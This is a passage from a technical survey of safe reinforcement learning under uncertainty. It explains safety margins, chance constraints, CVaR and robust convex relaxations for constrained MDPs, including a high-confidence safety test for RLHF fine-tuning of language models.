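| Simulation lemma, range of 2 | 0.500 | 0.611 | none | none |

Replacing the other 2 is harder. The figure 8/9 is the number of attempts under the worst model, so finding it requires solving the worst-case problem that the operator hoped to avoid.

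If the tightened problem has no solution, the limit may still be attainable, because the bound may just be loose. More data would help. About 48 logged attempts instead of 16 would shrink the generic margin enough for one policy to qualify, the one that attempts service at every working step. Long horizons make the problem much worse. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99 and the value range can reach 100, so the generic margin can be 9,900 times the model error e. If the safest policy beats the limit by 10, the margin is usable only when e is about 0.001 or less.

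A constant margin also tightens the constraint by the same amount for every policy. Suppose the operator could hire a second contractor whose success probability is exactly 0.4, with no uncertainty. A plan that uses only that contractor, with x = 5/17, meets the limit and earns 17/9. A margin of 17/171 would still require service of 4/19 and reduce the reward by about 0.10, even though this plan has no uncertainty to guard against. The robust Bellman equation avoids this because it penalizes a policy only for the uncertain transitions that the policy uses.

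### Slack and the price of a margin

No margin can exceed the slack, which is 13/45, or about 0.289, in the machine's nominal model.

Slack also determines how much a smaller margin m reduces reward. Suppose the best policy meets the limit exactly and the safest policy beats it by ξ. Choosing the safest policy with probability m/ξ before each run, and the best one otherwise, beats the limit by m on average and loses (m/ξ)(V* − V_safe) of reward. The best policy for the tightened limit loses no more than that. For the machine, ξ and V* − V_safe are both 13/45, so a margin of 0.099 lowers reward by exactly 0.099.

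Bai and colleagues prove that a margin κ reduces total reward by at most κ/φ, where φ is the slack, so halving the slack doubles the bound. The bound assumes that κ is at most φ/2 and that values are scaled so that total reward lies between 0 and 1.

Bai and colleagues' algorithm learns from a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action. It makes primal-dual updates to the occupancy measure and the multipliers of the tightened linear program, then averages the results. The error in the average shrinks as 1/√T with the number of samples T. The margin κ is set to shrink at the same rate, so that it is just large enough to cover the error. The resulting policy is within ε of the best reward and has zero violation after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier zero-violation result needed 1/ε⁵.

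The constraint violation is zero in expectation over the random samples, so a single training run can still return a policy that violates the constraint. The margin also accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the simulator.

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the agent controls a queue of up to five customers by choosing the probabilities of service and arrival. With a margin, the average constraint values over 200 simulations were strictly above the limit, and the reward was similar to the reward without a margin. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable constant exists in the formula for κ. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02, which makes κ about 0.0075, so the experiment supports using a small margin more than it supports the formula.

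### Staying safe while learning

An agent that learns in the real environment has to respect the cost limit while its estimates are still poor. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem over K episodes of H steps, with a cost that must stay at or below τ. Regret is the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the start. Earlier algorithms kept both regret and total constraint violation to the order of √K. The paper's algorithms keep regret at that order and reduce violation to zero if the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, or to a constant if it does not.

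The zero-violation algorithm OptPess-LP starts with a policy π⁰ whose cost c⁰ is below τ. It adds an allowance to the estimated cost of every state-action pair, and this allowance shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the pair. The margin is therefore larger for a policy that tries unfamiliar actions than for one that keeps to familiar ones.

The agent repeats π⁰ until the policy's estimated cost plus the allowance falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. It then solves a linear program before each episode to find the most rewarding policy whose estimated cost plus the allowance is within τ. The reward estimates include a bonus for rarely tried actions, which steers the agent towards data that will shrink the allowances. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode has an expected cost above τ.

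The leading term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(τ − c⁰), the inverse of the slack. When the slack is small, the bound on the number of opening episodes spent on π⁰ grows as 1/(τ − c⁰)². If π⁰ is barely safe, the agent can try little else and spends a long time learning about π⁰ alone.

Without a safe policy to start from, the agent cannot avoid some risk. OptPess-PrimalDual needs to know only that some policy achieves cost c⁰. In episode k it tightens the limit to τ − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The cost estimates are now optimistic, so the only caution comes from εₖ. Early on, εₖ is larger than the slack and no policy satisfies the tightened constraint. But the Lagrangian is still well defined, so the algorithm keeps running and the multiplier rises, which pushes later policies towards lower cost.

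Liu and colleagues prove that total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K, but the constant can be enormous. With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode, a slack of 1 and a 10% chance of error, their formula keeps εₖ above half the slack for about 10¹¹ episodes, and the proof allows for violations in all of them. An actual run may violate the limit far less, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

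Both algorithms take the slack as an input. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement with an algorithm called PMD-PD, whose multiplier needs no upper bound based on the slack. Its reward gap and violation both shrink as log T / T over T iterations. A variant, PMD-PD-Zero, reaches zero violation after enough iterations, with the same rate for reward. These rates assume that the algorithm can compute each policy's totals exactly, which a learner in an unknown environment cannot do.

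### FlexDOME and the cost of a decaying margin

The constant bound for OptPess-PrimalDual applies to the sum of cost minus limit over all episodes, so a very safe episode can cancel out an unsafe one. Suppose the machine ran for 1,000 episodes that alternated between no service and service of 2/9. The average would be exactly the required 1/9, so the total violation would be zero. The strong violation, which counts only the shortfalls, would be 500/9, or about 56.

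In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue that strong violation is the right measure when safe episodes cannot offset harmful ones, as in automated anaesthesia. They also want the guarantee to apply to the latest policy, not to an average over past policies. Earlier algorithms with guarantees for the latest policy had bounds on strong violation that grew as T^(6/7) or faster over T episodes. Others achieved √T, but their guarantees applied only to the average over past policies.

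The FlexDOME algorithm requires V_g ≥ b + εₜ in episode t, where the margin εₜ shrinks over time. The margin alone would not be enough, because primal-dual methods oscillate. The multiplier rises until the policy is too cautious, then falls until the policy is unsafe, and a large swing can exceed the margin. FlexDOME damps these swings by adding a bonus for random policies and a penalty for large multipliers, both with strength ρₜ.

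After an initial period, two inequalities hold in every episode:

- reward lost ≤ Dₜ + H log|A| ρₜ + (H/ξ) εₜ
- shortfall ≤ max(0, Dₜ + (4H/ξ) ρₜ − εₜ)

Dₜ measures how far the current policy and multiplier are from the ideal pair for that episode, |A| is the number of actions and ξ is the slack. The margin adds to the loss of reward and subtracts from the shortfall. In the reward bound, the margin is also divided by ξ, for the same reason as in the coin-toss argument.

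To keep the shortfall at zero, εₜ must not shrink faster than the errors it covers. The part of Dₜ left over from the starting policy shrinks as t^(−1/2), the part caused by the step size as t^(−1/3), and the part caused by estimating the environment from data only as t^(−1/6). Zuo and colleagues give ρₜ this slowest rate as well, so they make εₜ shrink as t^(−1/6) too, with an extra logarithmic factor that keeps it larger than the errors. Earlier proofs offset the sum of all errors with the sum of all margins, which doesn't work when safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones.

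Strong violation then grows no faster than a power of log T. In exchange, the agent gives up reward in every episode, and the losses add up to order T^(5/6) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 rather than 1,000 after a million episodes. Halving the average loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the √T rate. Zuo and colleagues derive these rates as the best balance within their framework, and say that changing how fast the parameters shrink would not alone achieve √T.

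They also prove that the latest policy has exactly zero violation and a reward within ε of the best after a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε). The proof assumes a known model, so it shows that the updates converge but does not cover errors in estimating the environment.

The theorem's constants are a more serious problem. The experiments use random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, so no policy can get a utility above 5, and the slack is at most 2.5. With a slack of 2.5, the theorem's formula gives a margin of about 26,000 in the first episode. The margin would take more than 10²⁷ episodes to fall to half the slack, and until then the theorem puts no useful limit on violations.

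In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiply the margin by 10⁻⁵, so it falls from about 0.26 to about 0.05 over 80,000 episodes. They also multiply the exploration bonus by 10⁻³. With these settings, averaged over five random seeds, FlexDOME keeps its violation near zero in each episode, while two other primal-dual methods oscillate and accumulate violations. Its reward is slightly lower than that of the stronger of the two when the limit is fixed. Removing the damping terms brings the oscillations back. Larger margins reduce violations further but also lower the reward more. These results are good evidence that a shrinking margin and damping work well together, but not for the theorem's margin, which would have made every one of these problems infeasible.

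A shrinking margin also makes sense only for errors that shrink. FlexDOME's data come from the environment in which it has to be safe, so its estimates improve as its margin falls. An operator whose machine is wearing out has the opposite problem, because the nominal model gets worse with time and the margin would be smallest when the machine most needs it. (Costs that an opponent changes during learning raise a separate difficulty, which a later section covers.)

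### Falling back on a safe policy

Tightening the limit makes the agent cautious from the first step of every run, even when nothing goes wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm, SOOPER, that keeps the original limit and intervenes only when the agent is about to run out of budget.

SOOPER needs a prior policy that is already safe but may perform poorly. A designer might train one in a simulator with pessimistic assumptions, or on logged data with a penalty for unfamiliar actions. At each step, the algorithm adds up two amounts:

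- the discounted cost so far in this run
- a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its intended action now and follows the prior policy afterwards

If the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future cost is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3.5 but not one with 4.2. Because the estimate already includes the cost of handing over to the prior policy, the agent can do so after any action that passes the check and still stay within budget on average. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works similarly, but tracks the probability of a violation rather than accumulated cost.

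The pessimistic estimate is another form of safety margin. Finding the worst model in the set at every step would take too much computation, so Wendl and colleagues evaluate the prior policy in the nominal model and add a penalty to the cost of each step. The penalty is the model's uncertainty at that state and action times a factor that includes γ/(1 − γ) and a bound on the one-step cost. Similar terms appear in the simulation lemma, but this penalty is large only where the model is uncertain, so it avoids the uniform penalty that made the generic margin infeasible for the machine.

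The agent trains in a learned model of the environment, where unsafe actions cause no harm. A simulated run ends whenever the real agent would have handed control to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely do better. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with no multiplier, so standard learning algorithms apply. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect data that will reduce the penalties. Without such data, the best policy might remain outside the set that the agent can show to be safe.

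Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint in every episode. They also bound regret over all of training. For N episodes, the bound scales as √N times a term that measures how hard the environment is to learn. Earlier methods often explored first and guaranteed good performance only at the end.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The environment has to be smooth, with known bounds on how quickly it changes from one state to another, and the learned model's error bars have to contain the true values. The prior policy must also have an expected cost no higher than the best constrained policy's from every state, not just the starting state. This is hard to guarantee for a policy trained on a flawed simulator. If the prior is unsafe in a state the designer never considered, handing control to it there does not help.

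The experiments estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks in an ensemble, and the resulting bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics. SOOPER still stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. It matched or outperformed every competing method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three obstacles, starting from a prior policy made in a simulator. Across five repetitions, the car stayed within its constraint and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward.

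### High-confidence margins for language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models. Developers commonly fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and then adjusts the language model to score well. Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. This constrained problem has a single step because the whole response counts as one action.

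The average cost comes from a sample of prompts, so a model that appears to meet the limit may not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin and a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into two sets and proceeds as follows:

1. Train the language model on one set, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit.
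2. Measure the trained model's costs on the other set and compute an upper confidence bound on the average.
3. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The allowance in the test is t × (standard deviation)/√n, where n is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the costs have a standard deviation of 2, a 95% bound adds about 0.33 to the average with 100 prompts and about 0.10 with 1,000. The training margin is deliberately larger than this formula gives, because training evaluates the model on the same prompts repeatedly and can overfit to them.

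The held-out test makes this margin less critical than the others in this section. If the training margin is too small, the model is more likely to fail the test, which wastes a training run but doesn't lead the developer to deploy an unsafe model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, the tolerance the user sets. The t-based bound is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, a reasonable approximation for large samples. They also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that assumption.

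They fine-tuned three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and report that the method produces safe models with high probability and improves both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. "Safe" here means that the average score from the learned cost model is within the limit for prompts like those in the test set. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, testing on more prompts will only make the developer more confident in an inaccurate average. The guarantee also doesn't cover users who send different kinds of prompts.

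Later work changes other parts of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to constraining the average cost, since an average can hide rare but catastrophic responses. They instead require that the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This limits the worst responses as well as the typical ones, but if the reference model sometimes produces very harmful responses, the trained model may produce them just as often.

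## Replacing an uncertain constraint with a convex one

A constant margin tightens the limit equally for every policy, including policies that avoid whatever is uncertain. If the designer can describe the uncertainty, the margin can depend on the policy, and a solver can choose the policy and its margin together.

Consider a cost limit d where the designer knows only that the table of costs c lies in some set C. In terms of the occupancy measure μ, the requirement is

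Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d for every c in C.

This is a separate linear constraint for every possible cost table. If C is a box or a ball, there are infinitely many of them, so no solver can check them one at a time. For many sets, a single convex constraint on μ implies all of them. A solver can then find the global optimum, and anyone can certify the solution by checking a single inequality.

### Safe and unsafe relaxations

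Some uncertain constraints have no exact convex form, so the designer has to approximate them, and the approximation can err in either direction.

Suppose a plan covers ten discounted steps and uses one of two coolants at each step. Each coolant has an 8% chance of coming from a bad batch, independently of the other. A step with bad coolant has a cost of 1, and a step with good coolant has a cost of 0. The operator wants the total cost to stay within 3 with at least 90% probability, a requirement known as a chance constraint.

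A plan that uses only one coolant breaks the limit 8% of the time, which is acceptable. A plan that uses each coolant for five steps has a cost of at least 5, which breaks the limit, whenever either batch is bad. This happens 15% of the time, which is too often. The mixed plan is halfway between the two single-coolant plans, so the set of acceptable plans isn't convex.

One way to get a convex problem is to optimize over the smallest convex set that contains all the acceptable plans. This relaxation is unsafe because the set also contains unacceptable plans, such as the five-five plan, which a solver might return.

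The operator could instead enlarge the uncertainty set and require the limit to hold no matter which batches are bad. Any plan that passed would be safe, but no coolant could cover more than three steps, so no plan could cover all ten. The operator would have to reject even the two single-coolant plans that meet the original requirement.

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) uses the term "convex conservative approximation" for a substitute that allows only solutions satisfying the original constraint. The best solution it allows may be worse than the true optimum.

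Unsafe relaxations are still useful for measuring how much value a cautious plan gives up. *Convex relaxations of chance constrained optimization problems* (2011) develops them to bound the best value that any acceptable solution could achieve. If a safe approximation achieves 95 and an unsafe relaxation shows that no acceptable plan can achieve more than 100, the safe plan gives up at most 5.

### Boxes and ellipsoids of costs

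When the transition probabilities are known, the flow constraints are fixed and only the cost coefficients are uncertain. The robust counterpart of the constraint replaces the uncertain total cost with its largest value over C.

For a box, each cost lies within w(s, a) of its mean c̄(s, a). Visits can't be negative, so the total is largest when every cost is at its upper end:

Σ μ(s, a) [ c̄(s, a) + w(s, a) ] ≤ d.

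This constraint is still linear. The robust problem is an ordinary CMDP with higher costs, and any method for CMDPs can solve it.

A box allows every cost to be at its worst at once, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. An ellipsoid excludes that case. Let σ(s, a) be the standard deviation of each cost, and write c = c̄ + σv, where v has one entry for each state and action and its length is at most Ω. The total then exceeds its mean by Σ μσv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when v points in the same direction as the vector of products μσ, so the robust counterpart is

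Σ μ c̄ + Ω √( Σ μ²σ² ) ≤ d.

The square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on μ, so it is a convex function of μ. An inequality of this form is a second-order cone constraint, and *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) notes that commercial solvers handle problems with such constraints efficiently.

For example, suppose a plan makes six discounted visits to one state-action pair and four to another. The two costs are independent, with means of 0.1 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. The mean total is 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.8. The two costs contribute deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, so the total has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

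If each cost can be up to two standard deviations from its mean, the worst total over the box is 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 3.2. The ellipsoid with Ω = 2 just fits inside that box, and its worst total is 1.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.8. The costs that produce this total are 0.16 and 0.46, compared with 0.20 and 0.50 at the corner of the box. With a limit of 3, the plan is feasible under the ellipsoid but not the box.

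### Chance constraints on the total cost

The radius Ω is still a choice, and a chance constraint gives a way to make it:

Pr( Σ μ c ≤ d ) ≥ p.

The probability here describes the designer's uncertainty about the costs, and the total is still an average over runs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) instead limits the probability that the cost of a single run is too high. A plan could meet the limit on average for every possible cost table and still exceed it in many runs.

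Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the reward version of this problem. They choose a policy to maximize the level that the expected reward reaches with a given probability. When the rewards are Gaussian and the transitions are known, the problem becomes a second-order cone program. The same reasoning applies to costs. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian costs is Gaussian, so the chance constraint is equivalent to

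mean + z × deviation ≤ d,

where z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. At 95%, z is 1.645. The example plan's bound is 1.8 + 0.82 = 2.62, which is within the limit of 3.

This is the ellipsoidal constraint with Ω = 1.645, but that ellipsoid contains the true pair of costs only 74% of the time. The constraint can still hold with 95% probability because the plan also satisfies it for many cost tables outside the ellipsoid. An ellipsoid that contains the true costs 95% of the time needs a radius of 2.45, which raises the bound to 3.02, so the plan is rejected.

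The smaller radius is justified if the Gaussian describes the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, as a Bayesian posterior does. It can be too small if the means are raw estimates, because an optimizer favors actions whose costs the data understate. The chosen plan can then break the limit more than 5% of the time. A set that contains the true costs with 95% probability protects whichever plan the optimizer picks.

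The Gaussian assumption is also strong. In *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025) drop it and use standard probability inequalities to derive safe approximations. The approximation with the weakest assumptions needs only the means and covariances of the costs. It uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality (Cantelli's inequality) to replace z with √(p / (1 − p)), which is √19, or about 4.36, at 95%. If the costs are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are about as rare as under a Gaussian, the factor is √(−2 ln(1 − p)), or about 2.45 at 95%.

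| What the designer assumes about the costs | Factor at 95% | Bound on total cost | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.645 | 2.62 | met |
| Independent and sub-Gaussian, with parameters 0.05 and 0.1 | 2.448 | 3.02 | narrowly missed |
| Means and covariances only | 4.359 | 3.98 | missed |

The limit is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If costs are Gaussian, the plan has a 0.8% chance of exceeding it, but without that assumption Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 14.8%. Whether the plan is acceptable therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which a designer with little data may not know. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set. If the set fixes certain moments or limits a φ-divergence from a reference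 distribution, the problem is still a second-order cone program. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, also require integer variables and are harder to solve.

In every row of the table, the term added to the mean is a safety margin that depends on the plan. It is 0.82 in the Gaussian row and 2.18 in the Cantelli row. The margin shrinks if the plan moves visits to actions whose costs are known more precisely, or spreads visits across actions so that independent errors partly cancel. If the errors in the two costs were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

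More information doesn't always give a tighter bound. Suppose the costs are independent and bounded, with ranges of 0 to 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which Varagapriya and colleagues also use, gives a 95% bound of 4.25, even though the total cannot exceed 3.2. The inequality works better when many small errors can cancel. With 100 equally visited state-action pairs and equal ranges, its margin would be about a quarter of the box's margin.

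### Several limits at once

Two limits that each hold with 95% probability may hold together with a lower probability. *Joint chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022), an earlier paper by Varagapriya and colleagues, splits a joint constraint into separate ones using a Gumbel–Hougaard copula, a formula for how random quantities vary together. Its parameter θ equals 1 for independence and grows with the strength of the dependence. With two limits, a joint requirement of 95% and an equal split, each limit must hold with 97.5% probability if θ = 1 and 96.4% if θ = 2. The Cantelli factor rises from 4.36 at 95% to 6.20 if θ = 1 and 5.20 if θ = 2.

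The copula approach assumes the dependence between the totals doesn't change with the policy. This is hard to justify, because two totals become more closely related if the policy visits states that affect both. A simpler option is to divide the 5% error budget equally, so each limit may fail 2.5% of the time. This needs no assumption about dependence, and its factor is 6.24, barely above the factor for independence.

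For costs with known bounds, Varagapriya and colleagues also construct a linear program that keeps every safe policy but may also admit unsafe ones. It uses the fact that if the mean total cost exceeds the limit, the probability of breaking the limit is at least the mean excess divided by the largest possible excess. With a limit of 1.7 and costs of at most 0.2 and 0.5, the example plan has a mean excess of 0.1 and a largest excess of 1.5. It must therefore break the limit at least 6.7% of the time, so a designer who requires the limit to hold with 95% probability can reject the plan without knowing the cost distribution. The gap between this program's optimal value and that of a safe approximation bounds how far the safe policy is from optimal.

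### Conditional value at risk and sampled constraints

For general distributions, even checking a chance constraint can be hard. Nemirovski and Shapiro give the example of a linear constraint whose coefficients are uniformly distributed in a box. The feasible set is convex for error probabilities below one half, but no algorithm can accurately compute the probability of violating the constraint in polynomial time unless P = NP.

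Nemirovski and Shapiro put an upper bound on the probability that the total cost Z exceeds the limit d. This probability is the average of a step function that is 0 when Z is at most d and 1 when Z is larger. The step function isn't convex, so they replace it with a convex function that is never below it. The average of the convex function is at least the probability, so keeping that average below 1 − p is enough to satisfy the chance constraint.

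The tightest function in their family is a hinge. It is 0 until Z reaches d − t, then rises in a straight line to 1 at Z = d and keeps rising. If the designer may choose t > 0 freely, the resulting constraint is equivalent to

CVaR(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / (1 − p) } ≤ d.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at p = 95% is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The chance constraint limits only the value at risk, which is the point where the worst 5% begins. CVaR averages the outcomes beyond that point, so it can't be lower. Any plan that keeps CVaR within the limit therefore also satisfies the chance constraint. For the example plan with Gaussian costs, CVaR is 2.83 and the value at risk is 2.62, both within the limit of 3.

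CVaR and the chance constraint rank the two coolant plans in opposite order. With a single coolant, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of an 8% chance of a cost of 10 and a 2% chance of no cost, so CVaR is 8. With an even split, most of the worst tenth has a cost of 5, and CVaR is 5.3. Splitting lowers CVaR because it makes overruns smaller, but it does worse on the chance constraint because it makes them more frequent. Both plans exceed a CVaR limit of 3, so using that limit is over-cautious if only the frequency of violations matters. If a cost of 10 does more damage than a cost of 5, CVaR may describe the operator's aim better than the chance constraint it replaces.

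CVaR can also be difficult to compute, even for a linear total of simple, independent costs. Replacing the hinge with an exponential function gives the Bernstein approximation, which is looser but efficient to compute if the costs are independent and have computable moment generating functions.

Sampling avoids assumptions about the distribution. The designer draws N cost tables at random and requires the limit to hold for each, which gives N linear constraints. The solution might still violate the chance constraint if the sample is unlucky. To keep the chance of that below δ, Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a sufficient sample size of

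N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n,

where n is the number of decision variables and α = 1 − p. With two variables, α = 5% and δ = 1%, this is 655 tables. With 200 variables and α = 1%, it is 285,063. A second-order cone approximation needs only one constraint for each limit, however small α is, but it requires knowledge of the costs' moments or bounds that sampling doesn't.

### Why uncertain transitions are harder

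In the machine's linear program, the flow constraint for the service state is z = ½un, where z is the discounted time in service, u is the probability that an attempt succeeds and n is the discounted number of attempts. This constraint is linear if u is a fixed number, but not if u is unknown, because it then multiplies two unknowns, u and n.

Using the range of u to remove the product is unsafe because it lets the planner choose the model. Since u is between 0.25 and 0.75, z must be between n/8 and 3n/8, and both bounds are linear. A solver that maximizes reward will set z to 3n/8, as if every attempt succeeded with probability 0.75. This gives the same plan as checking the limit only at u = 0.75, and that plan fails even if the nominal estimate is right.

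A safe formulation has to require the limit for every u, and each u has its own occupancy measure. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, uses duality to replace the search for the worst model with a finite set of constraints. The result is a second-order cone program with bilinear constraints, which still contain products of two unknowns. The problem is therefore no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best. (Non-convexity also matters for Lagrangian methods, as a later section explains.)

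Chance constraints pose the same difficulty. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) cites Delage and Mannor's result that optimizing the reward a policy achieves with high confidence is NP-hard in general, and approximates the problem with a robust MDP. Varagapriya and colleagues find convex approximations when costs and transitions are both random, but only under conditions on how the transitions deviate from their means.

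If the uncertainty set is rectangular and convex, the robust Bellman equation avoids these products. Sets that lack either property remain difficult, but a designer can enclose such a set in a simpler one. This is safe because it gives the imaginary opponent more choices.

### Factored models

Many systems consist of parts that change independently. In a factored MDP, the state lists the condition of each part, and the probability of the next state is the product of one probability for each part, so the designer has far fewer quantities to estimate. But multiplying convex uncertainty sets generally produces a non-convex set.

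*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) compares three ways to find the worst case. Suppose two machines fail independently in the next step, the first with probability q₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second with probability q₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The exact method tries every corner, meaning every combination of the extreme values of q₁ and q₂. This works because the expected value of the next state is linear in each of q₁ and q₂ when the other is fixed, so the worst case is always at a corner. This example has only four corners, but the number can grow exponentially in larger models.

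Interval arithmetic bounds each joint outcome separately. The probability that both machines fail is between 0.02 and 0.18, and the probability that only the second fails is between 0.04 and 0.24. The relaxed set contains every distribution that satisfies the bounds on all four outcomes. One of these distributions assigns 0.18 to both failing and 0.24 to only the second failing, so the second machine fails with probability 0.42, although the true maximum is 0.30. The two upper bounds can't be reached together because 0.18 requires q₁ = 0.6 and 0.24 requires q₁ = 0.2.

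McCormick relaxation keeps q₁ and q₂ in the problem and adds linear inequalities that connect them to their product h. For example, q₁ − 0.2 and q₂ − 0.1 are both non-negative, so their product is too. Multiplying it out gives

h ≥ 0.1q₁ + 0.2q₂ − 0.02.

The other combinations of limits give three similar inequalities. Applying them to all four outcomes brings the second machine's largest failure probability back to 0.30.

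Both relaxations contain every distribution in the original set, so the value they return is never better than the exact worst case, and any statistical guarantee for the original set still holds. Schnitzer and colleagues measured how much each relaxation loses when every probability can vary by 0.025:

| Task | Exact method, time | Interval arithmetic, loss and time | McCormick, loss and time |
|---|---|---|---|
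| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2,536 s | 11%, 6 s | 0%, 44 s |
| Chain | 778 s | 36%, 0.6 s | 0%, 8 s |
| Stock trading | 67.6 s | 31%, 16 s | 0%, 67.5 s |
| System administrator | 66.7 s | 8%, 34 s | 0%, 64.1 s |

McCormick relaxation matched the exact value to the reported precision on all seven tasks tested, though this does not prove that the relaxation is always exact. It saved almost no time on the last two tasks in the table. Its tighter sets reduced the data needed. In the aircraft task, learning without the factored structure took a million trajectories to reach a given guarantee, while interval arithmetic took 100,000 and McCormick relaxation took 60,000.

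These experiments optimize a single objective with no separate constraint. The same relaxations can certify that a fixed policy meets a cost limit by bounding its cost, but finding the best policy that meets the limit still requires a constrained optimization algorithm.

### Models with shared parameters

For the machines serviced by a single crew, one unknown quantity affects several transition probabilities, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the robust problem is hard to solve exactly. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) assumes that the designer knows the formulas connecting the probabilities to the shared parameters, but not the parameters' values.

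Suppose attempts succeed with probability u on new machines and 0.8u on worn ones. Data on new machines put u between 0.25 and 0.75. Data on worn machines put 0.8u between 0.32 and 0.70, so u must also be between 0.4 and 0.875. Combining the two sets of data narrows u to between 0.4 and 0.75, and the success probability on worn machines to between 0.32 and 0.60.

In a larger model, the same step produces a region of possible parameter values. The method then encloses the models in that region in a rectangular set, in one of three ways:

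- The tightest option lets the opponent choose a different point in the region for each state and action. With linear formulas, this requires a linear program for every state-action pair in each pass of the Bellman equation, unless the corners of the region are few enough to list.
- A cheaper option finds the smallest and largest value of each distinct formula over the region. This takes two linear programs per formula, before the Bellman recursion starts.
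- The third option finds a range for each parameter and ignores how the parameters depend on one another. It takes two linear programs per parameter but can be looser than the original intervals.

McCormick inequalities replace any products of parameters in the formulas with linear constraints. If the formulas are correct, each rectangular set contains the true model with at least the chosen confidence.

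Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories and bounded the value of the true optimal policy at 99.9% confidence. For the smallest version of a Mars rover task, treating the transitions separately gave a range of 0 to 0.797 for the probability of success. Computing a range for each formula narrowed this to 0.488–0.515 and increased the total time only from 92 to 115 seconds. The tightest option didn't finish within two hours. In the largest betting game, the range for the expected reward shrank from 17.5–263 to 56.5–65.5.

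No option was best on every task. One betting task had 185,209 distinct formulas, and only the original intervals and the parameter ranges finished in time. But in an engagement task, the parameter ranges gave much wider bounds (16.6 to 5,422) than the original intervals (38.4 to 49.3).

The guarantee depends on the formulas being correct, and they come from the designer rather than the data. The data can sometimes reveal that they are wrong. For example, if the data on worn machines had given a range of 0.65 to 0.90, u would have to be above 0.81, which contradicts the data on new machines. When the formulas are correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most δ, the permitted chance of error, so it is evidence against them. The designer can then go back to the separate intervals. But formulas can be wrong without producing a contradiction, and the narrower ranges would then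 exclude the true model.

### Neural policies with uncertain observations

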